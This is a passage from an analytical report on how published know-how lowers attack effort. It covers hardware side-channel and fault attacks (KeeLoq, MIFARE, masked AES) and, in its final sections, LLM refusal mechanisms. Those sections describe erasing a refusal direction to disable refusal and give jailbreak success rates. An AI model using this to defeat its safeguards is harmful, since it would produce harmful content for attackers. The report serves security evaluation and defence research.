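Publishing the design moves the chip from the moderate band to the basic one, and publishing the procedure moves it below the lowest band. The chip is the same in all three columns. The exploitation score is also the same, because the second attacker had instructions from the start, so the entire reduction comes from the identification score.

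The form of know-how determines whether it lowers the expertise score. Evaluators rate someone who can turn a newly published paper into a working attack as an expert, and someone who can follow a detailed existing procedure as proficient. A paper that explains a weakness might therefore save an attacker weeks without reducing the skill needed. When a laboratory invents a new kind of attack, the effort of inventing it earns points only until a date set by the certification authorities. After that, evaluators assume any attacker could already have the technique.

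The points put knowledge of a design and time spent on an attack on the same scale, though they don't convert into hours or euros. Critical knowledge scores six points, the same as more than four months of work in the identification phase. Critical+ knowledge scores nine, more than any amount of time. These comparisons reflect the judgement of evaluators and chip makers, and they apply only as long as the attacker can't get the knowledge some easier way.

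One such way is to work the design out from the chip. If the expert in the example could do that with six extra weeks and the same class of equipment, the time score would rise from 3 to 5 and the knowledge score would fall from 6 to 0, for a total of 22, which is enhanced-basic. The rating is based on the easier attack, so keeping a design secret can add no more points than reconstructing it would. The maker would therefore get 22 points, not 26, however well he protected his documents.

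Some evaluators have wondered whether knowledge needs its own score. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, O'Donoghue (2026), the chair of an industry group on attack ratings, raises the option, for software attacks, of counting the time spent on reverse engineering instead. He lists AI agents as a new topic under the same heading. If agents make reverse engineering quicker, a secret design will be worth fewer points under either method. O'Donoghue also complains that people apply the card method to products it was never meant for, such as connected devices that their makers patch regularly and that attackers mostly approach over a network, where the number of chips an attacker uses up is irrelevant.

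### Practising on a weaker device

The sixth factor covers special versions of the product that makers supply to speed up testing. An open sample lets the evaluator run his own test programs or switch off some protections. A sample with known secrets has its protections on but contains a key that the evaluator knows or has chosen.

An open sample can save an evaluator a lot of work. To find the one spot on a chip where a flash of light causes a useful error, he has to vary the position, timing, beam width and energy, which produces an enormous number of combinations. The finished product may also detect the attempt and disable itself, so he ruins one chip after another. On an open sample, he can scan the whole surface with a test program without losing any chips. He still has to adjust the attack for the real product, but he knows where to look. Samples with known secrets similarly help with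 profiled attacks such as the template attack, where the attacker first has to learn how a copy of the device leaks information.

When evaluators attack a product using a sample that a criminal wouldn't have, they score the attack twice so that the product isn't marked down for that help. They first estimate what the attack would take without the sample. They then score what they did with it, adding points for how hard the sample is to get. The lower total normally counts.

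In an invented case, an attack without an open sample takes over a month (5 points) and uses between 30 and 100 chips (2 points). With an open sample, it takes less than a week (2) and only a few chips (0), but the maker gives such samples only to named partners under strict contracts, which makes them sensitive (5). Both routes total 7 points because the effort of stealing the sample cancels out the savings in time and chips.

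Evaluators have to lower an open sample's score if a sibling product offers the same feature, because the criminal then doesn't need to steal anything. ENISA uses "sibling" for a similar device, already on sale, with fewer protections active or more functions available, such as a cheaper chip for a less demanding market. If anyone can buy the sibling but it isn't publicly known to work as a substitute, it scores 2 points for the effort of finding this out. In the example, the attack would drop from 7 points to 4. It would drop to 2 once the resemblance became public knowledge, even though the certified chip hadn't changed.

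ENISA makes one exception in the maker's favour, for attacks that would be hopeless without an open sample. Evaluators treat such an attack as impractical if open samples aren't public and the maker formally states that users can't reach the same function on an ordinary device. The exception holds only if no related device offers the function, so makers have to analyse whether one does. The question of whether a related system can substitute for the target also arises when an attacker studies another language model because he can't open the one he wants to break.

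### KeeLoq and MIFARE Classic

The points are expert estimates, but in two famous cases real attacks did take less effort after discovery. KeeLoq is a cipher used in remote controls for garage doors and cars. Each press of the button sends a new encrypted code, so a thief who records one can't reuse it. Each remote has its own key, and every receiver contains a manufacturer key that it uses to derive the keys of that maker's remotes. Anyone who gets the manufacturer key can therefore make new remotes.

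Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum attacked KeeLoq with differential power analysis. In *KeeLoq and Side-Channel Analysis*, Paar, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2009) describe how the attack developed over about two years. They knew the cipher but hardly anything about how the chips ran it, and they spent a surprisingly long time taking measurements and wondering why nothing worked. By 2008, they could repeat the attack in less than an hour for a remote's key and less than a day for a manufacturer key, according to their announcement, which Schneier (2008) reproduced in *KeeLoq Still Broken*.

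The manufacturer key was the harder of the two to recover. The receivers ran the cipher in software, and their traces became more misaligned with each round, so the team needed about 10,000 of them. Then the chip maker's suggested program for the receivers appeared on the internet. Most of its steps took a constant time, but the time for one table lookup varied with the data. Knowing this, the team devised an attack that needed a single trace.

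| Attack on KeeLoq | Key | Traces | What the attackers had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential power analysis, 2008 | one remote's | about 6 to 30 | the cipher, but not the chip's design |
| Differential power analysis, 2008 | manufacturer's | about 10,000 | the cipher, but not the receiver's program |
| Simple power analysis, 2009 | manufacturer's | 1 | the cipher and the program |
| Differential power analysis, 2025 | one remote's | about 10,000 | the published attack and cheap equipment |

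The drop from 10,000 traces to one is a good example of how much work understanding a program can save, because the same team attacked the same kind of receiver before and after seeing the code. The comparison is imperfect because the team had also gained experience and switched to a different kind of attack, but Paar and colleagues attribute the new attack directly to what they saw in the code.

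*On the Power of Power Analysis in the Real World* (Eisenbarth, Kasper and colleagues, 2008) reports that someone with the manufacturer key can clone a remote after overhearing at most two of its messages, without touching it. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, pointed out in its notice for a talk on the attack that criminals could hire specialists for the difficult part. ENISA's evaluators would give exploitation no points in this situation.

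The last row of the table shows the cost of repeating the attack 17 years later. In *Aplicação prática da quebra do KeeLoq*, Junior and Lagrota used a home-made circuit that cost under $25, while the Bochum team's oscilloscope had cost over $1,000. Their circuit took far fewer readings per second, so they needed 10,000 traces instead of a few dozen. Recording one every two seconds took less than six hours. They tested remotes from two manufacturers and found that each used the same key in all its remotes, so a single recording session was enough to expose all of a manufacturer's remotes.

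Secrecy was more complete for MIFARE Classic, a contactless card chip whose maker, NXP, kept the cipher secret. MIT Technology Review's *How Smart Is a Smart Card?* (2008) reported that over a billion of the chips had been sold and that London's and Boston's transit cards used them. An attacker who doesn't know the cipher can't even try keys at random, because he can't check whether a guess is right.

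In *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, Nohl, Evans and colleagues used a mostly automated method to recover a cipher from the silicon alone, which most people had thought too expensive. Nohl (2008), in *Secret Algorithms in Hardware*, shows the steps: dissolve the card, polish the chip down layer by layer, with sandpaper if necessary, and photograph each layer through a simple optical microscope. The photographs reveal the logic gates and how they connect. The work took skill and patience but only ordinary equipment.

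The cipher turned out to have a 48-bit key, which allows about 281 trillion possibilities. Nohl (2008) estimated that trying them all would take 50 minutes on a $100,000 cluster of special chips. This search was unnecessary because weaknesses in the cipher allowed an algebraic attack that took 30 seconds on an ordinary PC. A team at Radboud University in the Netherlands also reverse-engineered the cipher, and could calculate all the keys from one recorded exchange between a card and a reader. NXP asked a court to stop the team from publishing, but the judge refused in July 2008 (Radboud University, *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*).

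Secrecy made KeeLoq's program more laborious to attack, while in MIFARE's case it hid how easy the card was to break. Nohl concluded that obscurity adds security only in the short run and does harm later because outside experts could not review the design.

### The first attacker and the follower

Attacks on cars also take less effort once the method is known, but carmakers' rating method hides the difference. The international standard for vehicle cybersecurity offers, as one example, a points method much like ENISA's but without separate scores for identification and exploitation. To see how this affects the results, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, scored four physical attacks on unprotected car electronics twice, once for the first person to develop the attack and once for a follower who has the published method. Both scores assumed unlimited access to the part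 and a public design, so only the state of expert knowledge differed.

| Attack | First attacker | Follower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory through an open debugging port | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Glitching the voltage to get past an access check | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Power analysis of an unprotected cipher | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Disturbing a start-up or update check with an electromagnetic pulse | 27 | 11 | 16 |

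On this scale, 27 points makes an attack barely feasible and 11 makes it highly feasible. Publishing a method therefore moves the last attack from one end of the scale to the other. For the open port, know-how lowers the score by only one point because there was almost nothing to discover.

The 16-point difference depends heavily on the scale. It comes entirely from time, since the standard gives 17 points for up to six months' work and 1 point for up to a week. ENISA's evaluators would give 5 or 6 points and 2 points for the same periods in the identification phase, a difference of 3 or 4. Breier and Hou also chose the levels themselves, based on published attacks, and didn't time anybody. The study is better evidence that the rating depends on which attacker the evaluator has in mind than of how much work a publication saves.

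Breier and Hou recommend scoring for the follower, who repeats an attack that someone else worked out, because a car may stay on the road for well over a decade and the method will probably become public in that time. They would also score knowledge of the design as public unless there is evidence that an attacker needs information he can't recover from a part he has bought. They would give no credit for a description of the protections, since it shows that the protections exist but not how strong they are. For the attacks with the worst consequences, they would require carmakers to show results from tests on the finished hardware.

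## Which hardware countermeasures hold when the attacker knows them?

Attackers usually eventually learn how a chip's protections work, whether from a leaked manual, someone else's paper or their own study of the silicon. Some protections then lose most of their value, while others remain nearly as hard to defeat because they depend on random numbers that the chip generates afresh in every run.

### Noise and hiding

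Engineers can respond to power analysis by making the leak harder to detect. One way is to balance the circuit, as in dual-rail logic, where a pair of wires carries each bit. The chip sets both wires to 0 before each step, then raises one of them for a 0 and the other for a 1, so exactly one wire switches whatever the data. This takes about twice as much wiring, and the balance is never perfect. Kocher and colleagues point out that a component's power use depends on details such as wire routing, which designers find hard to control and later design tools may change. Engineers can also add noise with extra circuits whose power use varies at random.

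Both methods lower the correlation between the attacker's prediction and his measurements, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. The number of traces he needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of this correlation. On the AES smart card described earlier, the two piles of traces differed by 5 units on average, and single readings had a standard deviation of about 10, so the correlation is about 0.24. An attacker who wants the gap to be five times the random error needs 400 traces. If balancing halves the gap, the correlation drops to about 0.12 and he needs 1,600 traces.

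Averaging limits how much this helps the defender. Each new trace reduces the random error in the average but not the signal, so with enough traces the attacker can detect any signal that remains. If engineers reduce the signal to a hundredth of its original size, the attacker needs 4 million traces instead of 400. A card that performs 100 encryptions per second lets the attacker record them in 11 hours. Kocher and colleagues wrote in 2011 that better software could make it practical to analyse billions of traces.

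Knowing the design helps the attacker remove noise before he averages the traces. He can filter out all noise except what is at the same frequencies as the signal. He may also be able to run the same message many times and average those traces first. Kocher therefore advised evaluators to give little weight to noise when they estimate how much a device leaks.

Random timing is weaker still. The chip inserts pauses or dummy operations, or shuffles the order of its steps, so that the attacker doesn't know when the important operation happens. If it can fall at any of ten moments, a given moment contains the signal in only a tenth of the traces. The average gap there is ten times smaller, and an attacker who looks only at that moment needs a hundred times as many traces. But if he knows which ten moments are possible, he can add up the readings from all of them. The sum always contains the signal,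 along with the noise of ten readings, so he needs only ten times as many traces. With the numbers from the smart card, this works out as follows:

| Protection and attacker's method | Traces needed |
|---|---|
| No random timing | 400 |
| Ten possible moments, attacker looks at one | 40,000 |
| Ten possible moments, attacker adds up all ten | 4,000 |
| Attacker recognises the pauses and cuts them out | 400 |

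The last row covers the chip described earlier whose pauses look different from real work. Combining several kinds of noise makes the pauses harder to recognise.

### Masking

Masking makes each value in the chip random instead of trying to hide it. It uses the operation XOR, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. To protect a secret byte *x*, the chip draws random bytes and represents *x* by *d* shares:

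*x* = *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ XOR … XOR *x*d

The chip picks all but one of the shares at random and calculates the last so that the equation holds. With two shares, it might split the secret byte 10110010 into a random share, 01101100, and a calculated share, 11011110. It draws new shares for each run. Any single share is equally likely to be any of the 256 possible bytes, so an attacker who learns only one share learns nothing about *x*. Ordinary differential power analysis therefore shows no spike, even if the attacker's key guess is right.

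The chip also has to compute with the shares without recombining them. It can apply operations such as XOR to each share separately, but lookup tables are harder. One solution for two shares is to build a new table for each run, with its entries shuffled according to one random byte and disguised with another.

RSA has a similar defence, called blinding. In the earlier example, *N* is 143, the public exponent is 7 and the signature of the message 5 is 125. The chip picks a random number, say 2, and raises it to the 7th power to get 128. It multiplies the message by 128 to get 640, which leaves a remainder of 68 when divided by 143. It signs 68 instead of 5 and gets 107. It then multiplies 107 by 72, which cancels the random 2 because 2 × 72 leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing the product by 143 leaves 125, the ordinary signature. Kocher's timing attack fails because the attacker has to simulate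 the chip's multiplications, which he can't do without knowing that the chip was signing 68.

Power analysis is still possible against masking, because all the shares pass through the chip and each of them leaks. The attacker can combine readings from several moments in the same trace. Suppose a secret bit is split into two shares, and a reading is +1 for a share of 1 and −1 for a share of 0, plus noise. Neither reading alone reveals the bit, but their product averages +1 when the bit is 0 (the shares are equal) and −1 when it is 1 (the shares differ).

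But multiplying the readings also multiplies their noise. If the noise in each reading has a variance of 10, the variance of the product for *d* shares is 11ᵈ − 1, which is 10 for one share, 120 for two and 1,330 for three. The number of traces the attacker needs rises in proportion to the product's variance, so it grows roughly as the noise variance of a single reading to the power *d*. Standaert (2016) therefore describes masking as noise amplification in *High (Physical) Security & Lightweight (Symmetric) Cryptography*.

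This calculation covers one method of attack, and a better method might need fewer traces. Suresh Chari and colleagues proved in 1999 that there is a limit to how much better it can be. According to Prouff and Rivain, in *Masking against Side-Channel Attacks*, they showed that an attacker who wants to identify a shared bit almost with certainty needs at least about σᵈ traces, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Since σ is the square root of the variance, this guaranteed minimum grows more slowly than the cost of the attack by multiplication:

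| Number of shares, with a noise variance of 10 | Approximate growth of the known attack | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 32 |

Chari's proof covered a single bit whose shares leak separately. In 2013, Prouff and Rivain extended it to an entire cipher. They assumed that the designer can set a noise level ω for every small step of the computation, and proved that one run leaks at most about 1/ωᵈ of information for *d* shares. Their proof also requires a component that renews the random shares without leaking anything, and no real chip is known to have one. Masure and Standaert compare this proof with two later ones in *Tight Bounds in the Noisy Leakage Model* and find that, for each weakness in one proof, at least one of the others fixes it.

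Adding shares enlarges the defender's circuit much more slowly than it lengthens the attack. Prouff and Rivain cite a general masking method that increases a circuit's size in proportion to the square of the number of shares. Going from two shares to four makes the circuit about four times as large but, with a noise variance of 10, makes the attack about a hundred times as long.

The number of shares, the tables and the program are all public, so the attacker may know them, but he still doesn't know the random bytes in a particular run. Knowing the design mainly saves him from having to search for which moments in a trace to combine. A trace with 100,000 measurements contains about 5 billion pairs of moments and over 160 trillion triples.

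### When masking fails

Masking works only if there is enough noise. If the noise variance in the example were 0.1 instead of 10, the variance of the product would be only 0.77 even with six shares, and an attacker could often read the secret bit from a single trace.

Real processors can come close to this. Adding shares to a processor with little noise mostly slows it down. In *Breaking Masked Implementations with Many Shares on 32-bit Software Platforms*, Bronchain and Standaert attacked AES on two common small processors. On the Cortex-M0 with six shares, fewer than ten traces narrowed the key to about 4 billion candidates, which take four seconds to search at a billion guesses per second. The Cortex-M3 with five shares was harder to attack, requiring 1,000 traces and a search through about 18 trillion keys, which takes five hours at the same speed.

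The shares also have to leak independently, which is easy to get wrong. Many chips draw power according to how many bits change when a new value overwrites an old one. Suppose the program stores the share 11011110 in a register and then overwrites it with the other share, 01101100. The bits that change are those where the shares differ, so the number of changes is the number of ones in the secret byte, which is four. The chip's power use now depends on the secret even though the chip never calculated it, so ordinary differential power analysis works again.

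Beckers, Wouters and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Secure Software Masking in the Real-World*, tested publicly available AES programs that use two-share masking and recovered keys with the ordinary attack that two shares should prevent. They also found software bugs and misconfigured random number generators. They stress that they didn't attack the theory of masking. A faulty generator is especially serious because predictable shares give no protection against someone who has read the program.

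The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published a more heavily protected AES program to encourage research. The program replaces every byte *x* with α·*x* + β, using a special arithmetic for bytes, and draws new random values of α and β for each encryption. It also processes the bytes in a shuffled order. A preliminary test of up to 100,000 measurements found no dependence on the data. But *Side-Channel Countermeasures' Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations* (Bronchain and Standaert, 2020) showed how to recover the key by dissecting the protections, so the test was weak evidence that the program was secure.

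Schorn (2023), in *Machine Learning 104*, later demonstrated a neural-network attack on the same program. The profiling data consisted of 500,000 traces, each with 2 million measurements, from a small processor whose key and random values were known. Schorn used the source code, the AES standard and some visual inspection to cut each trace to the 15,000 measurements most likely to matter, which reduced the number of possible pairs of measurements by a factor of almost 18,000.

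The network learned to estimate 34 hidden values from a trace: α, β, the 16 masked bytes and their 16 positions in the shuffled order. Its estimates of the masked bytes were only about four times as accurate as random guessing. But it gave a probability for every possible value, so Schorn could calculate the probability of each unmasked value by summing over all the combinations of α and β that would produce it. Combining the results from about 40 to 100 traces revealed the key. Schorn reports that the protections increased the running time from about 1,000 processor cycles to between 30,000 and 50,000.

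This was an easy setting for the attacker, with a slow clock and full control of the device. The attack still shows that masking protects a secret only if the attacker can't also measure the random numbers used for it. ANSSI had published the method, but α and β took new random values in each run, so the attacker couldn't know them in advance. The network estimated them from the power traces.

### Using interpretability to recover the masks

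A neural network can break a masked device without anyone understanding how, so an evaluator who uses one can tell the maker that the product failed but not which leak to fix. *It's Not Just a Phase* (Karayalçin, Krček and Picek, 2025) used interpretability to find out what such networks had learned. It is the most direct link between hardware attacks and interpretability, although the networks it examined were the attacker's tools rather than the target.

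The researchers studied networks that could already recover part of an AES key from one of three public collections of traces. They knew the correct key but did not use the masks. Their method relied on the networks improving in sudden jumps during training.

On the CHES_CTF dataset, the network made no progress for the first 15 passes through the data. By about the 40th pass, it had learned to distinguish secret bytes with many ones from those with few. Between the 70th and 85th passes, it also learned to distinguish bytes with an odd number of ones from those with an even number.

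Both abilities make sense if the network estimates how many ones each share contains. The secret byte is all ones if one share is all ones and the other all zeros, and it is all zeros if both shares are all ones. It has an odd number of ones exactly when one share has an odd number and the other an even number.

To test this explanation, the researchers plotted each trace along the two directions in which the network's activations varied most. The points formed a grid where odd and even alternated, with about nine steps along each side. A byte can contain zero to eight ones, which makes nine possibilities, so each side of the grid seemed to represent one share.

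They then changed the activations and watched how the output responded, a technique called activation patching. They fixed the activations in one direction near the edge of the grid, as if the share represented by that direction contained no ones. The secret byte would then have as many ones as the other share, so the network's output should reveal that number. Of the 256 possible bytes, one has no ones, eight have a single one, and so on, so they sorted the traces by output and assigned the number of ones in those proportions.

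From this they estimated the number of ones in each share for every trace, without being told the masks. The match between these estimates and the power readings spiked when the device loaded the mask and again later, as it handled the masked data, so they also learned when the device leaked this information.

The results were similar on a second collection, ESHARD, but less complete on a third, ASCAD, whose masking scheme is more complicated. On ASCAD, the network relied mainly on the two lowest bits of each byte. The researchers could influence its output by changing activations, but they couldn't extract the masks accurately.

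Karayalçin and colleagues describe this as a move from black-box to white-box evaluation. An evaluator who starts with only traces and a successful attack can learn which values leak and when, and tell the designers. An attacker gains less, since he needs a network that already breaks part of the key. But Karayalçin and colleagues note that some devices use the same mask for every byte. After breaking the easiest byte, an attacker could recover the mask and use it to attack the others almost as if they were unprotected. The study doesn't establish how much work this would save, so it is stronger evidence that interpretability can explain an attack than that it makes attacks easier.

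### Redundancy against faults

Masking and blinding don't stop a chip from releasing a wrong answer, and a single wrong RSA signature can reveal the key. The remedy is redundancy, which means repeating or cross-checking a computation to detect errors.

Checking an RSA signature with the public exponent takes little computation. In the earlier example, a fault changed the signature of the message 5 from 125 to 48. Before releasing the signature, the chip can raise 48 to the 7th power and find the remainder after division by 143. The remainder is 126 instead of 5, so the chip withholds the signature. With 65,537, a common choice of public exponent, the check takes 17 multiplications. Signing with a 2,048-bit exponent takes about 3,000 by square-and-multiply, and the faster method takes about a quarter of that time. Even with the faster method, the check adds only two or three percent to the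 signing time.

An attacker gains little from knowing that the chip makes this check. For the message 5, the correct signature is the only number below 143 that passes. He has to interfere with the check instead, for example with a second glitch that makes the processor skip the comparison. If each glitch works once in a hundred tries and the two are independent, both work once in 10,000 tries. At one try per second, the attack takes about three hours on average instead of less than two minutes. The program code helps him here because it shows when the comparison happens.

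Ciphers such as DES and AES have no public exponent to check against, so the chip can instead encrypt the message twice and compare the results. Running the encryptions one after the other doubles the time, and running them at once on two circuits doubles the area. The comparison catches a fault that affects only one encryption. But if a glitch corrupts the key before both encryptions use it, they produce the same wrong answer and the comparison passes. Disturbing a clock shared by two identical circuits can also cause the same error in both.

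Designers can reduce this risk by making the copies differ. The chip can run them at different times, or decrypt the result and compare it with the original message. A glitch is then less likely to cause matching errors. The probability of getting past both checks is the product of the probabilities of getting past each one only if the checks fail independently, so two copies with the same weakness may offer little more protection than one.

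Even a perfect comparison can leak a little information, because the attacker sees whether the chip released an answer. Suppose he can force a chosen bit of the stored key to 0 during a single run. The chip will detect an error and withhold its answer if the bit was 1, but answer normally if it was already 0. Repeating this for each bit would reveal a 128-bit key in 128 runs. The attack requires very precise control of the fault, but it works even if the chip never releases a wrong answer.

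### Protocols that tolerate leakage

Noise and masking make each trace less informative, but the attacker can collect more traces as long as the chip keeps using the same key. If a 128-bit key leaks a thousandth of a bit per use, 128,000 uses could in principle reveal all of it. Kocher thought there was no reliable way to rule out such small leaks in smart cards.

One solution is to limit how often the chip uses a key. Kocher and colleagues give the example of a device that destroys its 256-bit key after ten uses. To keep 192 bits unknown to the attacker, it can leak at most 64 bits in total, or 6.4 bits per use. If the key has to last for 65,536 uses, the device can leak only about a thousandth of a bit per use, and nobody can verify that a device leaks so little.

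Kocher therefore proposed changing the key before every transaction. The card and the server it communicates with start with the same 256-bit key. Before each transaction, both replace the key with its hash, using the public function SHA-256. This function turns an input into a 256-bit number that looks random, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. An attacker who has learned some bits of the old key can't convert them into bits of the new one, because every bit of the new key depends on all the bits of the old one.

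Let *L*₀ be the most that can leak during a key update and *L*₁ the most that can leak during a transaction, both in bits. Each key takes part in two updates, the one that creates it and the one that replaces it. The number of bits that the attacker still doesn't know is therefore at least:

256 − 2*L*₀ − *L*₁

If up to 10 bits leak per update and up to 20 per transaction, 256 − 20 − 20 = 216 bits remain secret. Leaks from different keys don't add up, so this holds however many transactions the card has performed. Even if 42 bits leaked during every update and transaction, 130 bits would remain, still far too many to search.

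The formula holds only if the leak during one update reveals no useful information about keys further along the chain. This is a reasonable assumption, since the chip hasn't calculated those keys yet, but evaluators still have to check it. The card also has to advance its transaction counter before it uses the key. Otherwise an attacker could cut the power after each measurement and make the card use the same key again.

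Both sides have to support the scheme and keep track of the current key, so a maker can't simply add it to a card that has to work with existing equipment. The calculation takes only one hash per transaction. Designers can arrange the keys in a tree so that the server can reach any key in a few steps instead of computing a long chain of hashes. Kocher and colleagues report that the EMV standard for payment cards includes this approach.

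Kocher also described a version for devices such as secure radios, which have no server. Two radios with a shared key *K* first agree on a new 128-bit number, to which both contribute. Starting from *K*, they go through the number bit by bit, applying one public hash function for each 0 and another for each 1. The result is the key for that conversation. An attacker can make a radio repeat some of these steps, but the calculation is the same each time, so he can't vary the data that the radio combines with a fixed secret. Differential power analysis relies on that variation.

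Repetition lets the attacker average away noise, so *L*₀ now has to cover everything he could learn by repeating a step as often as he likes. An intermediate key takes part in up to three kinds of step, so it can leak up to 3*L*₀ bits, or 30 bits if *L*₀ is 10.

According to Kocher and colleagues, a device with a conventional protocol may be easy to break even if it leaks only a billionth of a bit per operation, while a leakage-tolerant protocol can remain secure at more than ten bits per operation. The formula also lets an evaluator test the designer's claim by measuring the leakage and comparing it with the limit.

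### What remains after publication

The table compares the defences on the assumption that the attacker has the complete design but not the keys or random numbers.

| Defence | What still stands in the attacker's way | How the design helps him | Cost to the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing and noise | a weak signal, until he has enough traces | shows what to filter out | extra circuits and power |
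| Random timing | the position of each operation, unless he can recognise it | shows what pauses look like and where to search | longer running time |
| Masking and blinding | random values that change in every run | shows which readings to combine | from a few multiplications for RSA to 30–50 times the running time for ANSSI's AES |
| Redundancy | the need to get past the check as well | shows when the check happens | 2–3% for RSA signatures, about double for ciphers |
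| Key updates | the bits of the current key that haven't leaked | very little | one hash per transaction and a new protocol |

Masking and blinding remain effective after their designs are published because they use fresh randomness. Key updates do too, because the attacker lacks most of the current key and anything learned about it soon becomes useless. A signature check needs no secret, though its protection against a second glitch may partly depend on the attacker not knowing when the check runs. Physical noise is also random, but it only delays an attacker who can collect unlimited traces.

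Pauses and dummy operations depend on obscurity if an attacker who has seen the design can pick them out of a trace. Choosing their positions with an excellent random number generator doesn't help once he can see where they are.

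## Do interpretability findings make safeguards cheaper to defeat?

An attacker who learns what a chip's pauses look like can cut them out of his traces. Since 2024, researchers have published explanations of how trained refusal works that might help attackers in a similar way. It is hard to measure how much these explanations help, because most people who could use them already have the model's weights and can easily remove refusal with the weights alone.

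### What researchers have found about refusal

Researchers often reduce a model's activations to a single score with the same weighted sum that the simplest activation monitors use. With three activations and the multipliers 0.6, 0 and 0.8, activations of 5, 2 and 10 give a score of 11, and activations of 1, 7 and 1 give 1.4. Researchers call the multipliers a direction because three activations can be drawn as a point in space, and the score measures how far that point lies along a line defined by the multipliers.

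*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that one direction in each of 13 open chat models controlled refusal. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

Arditi and colleagues changed the activations and observed the effect on refusals. They erased the direction to test whether refusal depended on it, and added it to test whether it was enough to cause a refusal. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation would have been. A score that is high whenever a model refuses might only reflect the subject of the request, since a model refuses many requests about explosives and its activations also represent that they concern explosives.

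The 2024 causal test is strong evidence that the direction is an effective control in those 13 models, but weaker evidence that it is the only one. The test also explains little about how a model decides which requests are harmful. Similarly, cutting the wire to an alarm bell silences the bell, and connecting the wire to a battery makes it ring, but neither test shows how the alarm recognises a burglar or whether cutting the wire elsewhere would work just as well.

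According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. Under some jailbreaks, a model's activations still represent the request as harmful even though the model no longer refuses it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made because a request is unsafe, too vague, or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction in the model's activations, though the directions for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to the rest. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off, in which refusing more of the harmful requests also meant refusing more of the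 harmless ones. Using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that are easier to interpret, the researchers attribute this to a core of features shared by all the refusals, with other features shaping the style of a particular kind.

A more complicated refusal mechanism isn't necessarily harder to defeat. If all refusals share a core, an attacker may only need to affect that core, and several ways to control refusal give the attacker more options than one. However, erasing a direction left other refusal components in place, so the single-direction attack from 2024 may disable refusal less completely than it first seemed to.

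### What the weights give away on their own

According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusal from an open-weight model. Whoever runs the model can also switch off any separate monitor, and the developer can't fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded.

Retraining is the obvious way to remove refusals, and it doesn't require knowing which of a model's billions of weights produce them. People were already retraining open-weight models to remove refusals before Arditi and colleagues explained how refusal works.

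An explanation can therefore save these attackers at most the effort of retraining, which is already low. If retraining takes an afternoon and an explanation cuts this to ten minutes, it would save most of the work but enable very few people to do something they couldn't do before.

Arditi and colleagues' method might still leave the attacker with a better model, since they reported that it had minimal effect on the models' other abilities. But Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies of attacks and defences, that both retraining a model and editing its weights may damage its useful abilities. A proper comparison would have to measure this damage as well as the time.

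Hong and colleagues also ran their own tests, which give some idea of how much access to a model's internals helps an attacker who can change only the prompt. They sent 100 harmful requests to five open-weight models, using 16 black-box attacks and four that use signals from inside the model. On average, the black-box attacks turned a safe answer into a harmful one in 21.2% of cases, compared with 22.5% for the attacks that used internals.

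Averages understate the threat, since an attacker would use whichever attack works best:

| Model | Harmful answers with no attack | With the best of 16 black-box attacks | With the best of 4 attacks that use internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 55% | 71% | 81% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 52% | 85% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 90% | 98% |
| Phi-4-instruct | 18% | 80% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 97% | 78% |

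An attacker with the weights can use both white-box and black-box attacks, and their best result was 0 to 11 percentage points higher than with black-box attacks alone. There was little room for improvement because the best black-box attacks already worked well. The models also answered many of the requests without any attack, partly because Hong and colleagues had deliberately chosen 50 requests that models tended to answer.

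These figures measure how much access to a model's internals helps an attacker who doesn't understand them. The four attacks search for a prompt using internal signals such as gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output. Anyone with a model's weights can compute gradients without knowing what its activations represent.

### What an explanation adds

To isolate how much interpretability findings help an attacker, researchers have to compare two attackers who both have the weights, only one of whom uses those findings. In its abstract, *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (2025) makes this comparison and reports success rates of 80–95% within minutes or seconds on small open models, whereas earlier white-box methods often failed or took hours.

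The earlier methods relied on gradients, so they had the same access to the model as the new method, but they ignored how refusal works. The result is therefore the best available evidence that understanding refusal saves work. But the new method also searches differently, so some of the improvement may come from better engineering. The effect of knowledge is hard to isolate in the KeeLoq case too, because the researchers switched to a new kind of attack after seeing the receiver's program.

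The saving matters more the more often the attacker has to repeat the work. Cutting the time from two hours to two minutes would make an attack 60 times as fast, but ENISA's evaluators would take only one point off the identification score, because they already count any attack that takes less than a day as quick. The time saved is also computing time, which costs much less than an expert's time. But if every harmful request needed its own search, 1,000 requests would take 83 days with the slow method and 33 hours with the fast one.

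Explanations of model internals also help attackers more against some models than others. *Breaking Bad* audited eight open models with two interpretability-based methods. It obtained harmful answers in up to 91% of cases from a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B, while GPT-oss-120B resisted both methods. In the Qwen and Phi families, the smaller models mostly gave fewer harmful answers than the larger ones.

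The 91% figure doesn't establish that interpretability methods made the attack easier, because the audit didn't include a similar attacker without them, and retraining might have produced just as many harmful answers. The GPT-oss-120B result shows that methods that work very well on one model can fail on another, but it doesn't establish that the model would resist retraining.

Knowing how a safeguard works inside the model probably saves a little extra effort for an attacker who has the weights and can change them. It could save more for an attacker who can't change the target system and so needs a prompt that works on it.

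### How long closed systems hold out

Outsiders can't retrain or inspect a closed model, so they have to get past its safeguards by other means. The best measurements of how much effort this takes come from tests AISI ran with the companies' cooperation.

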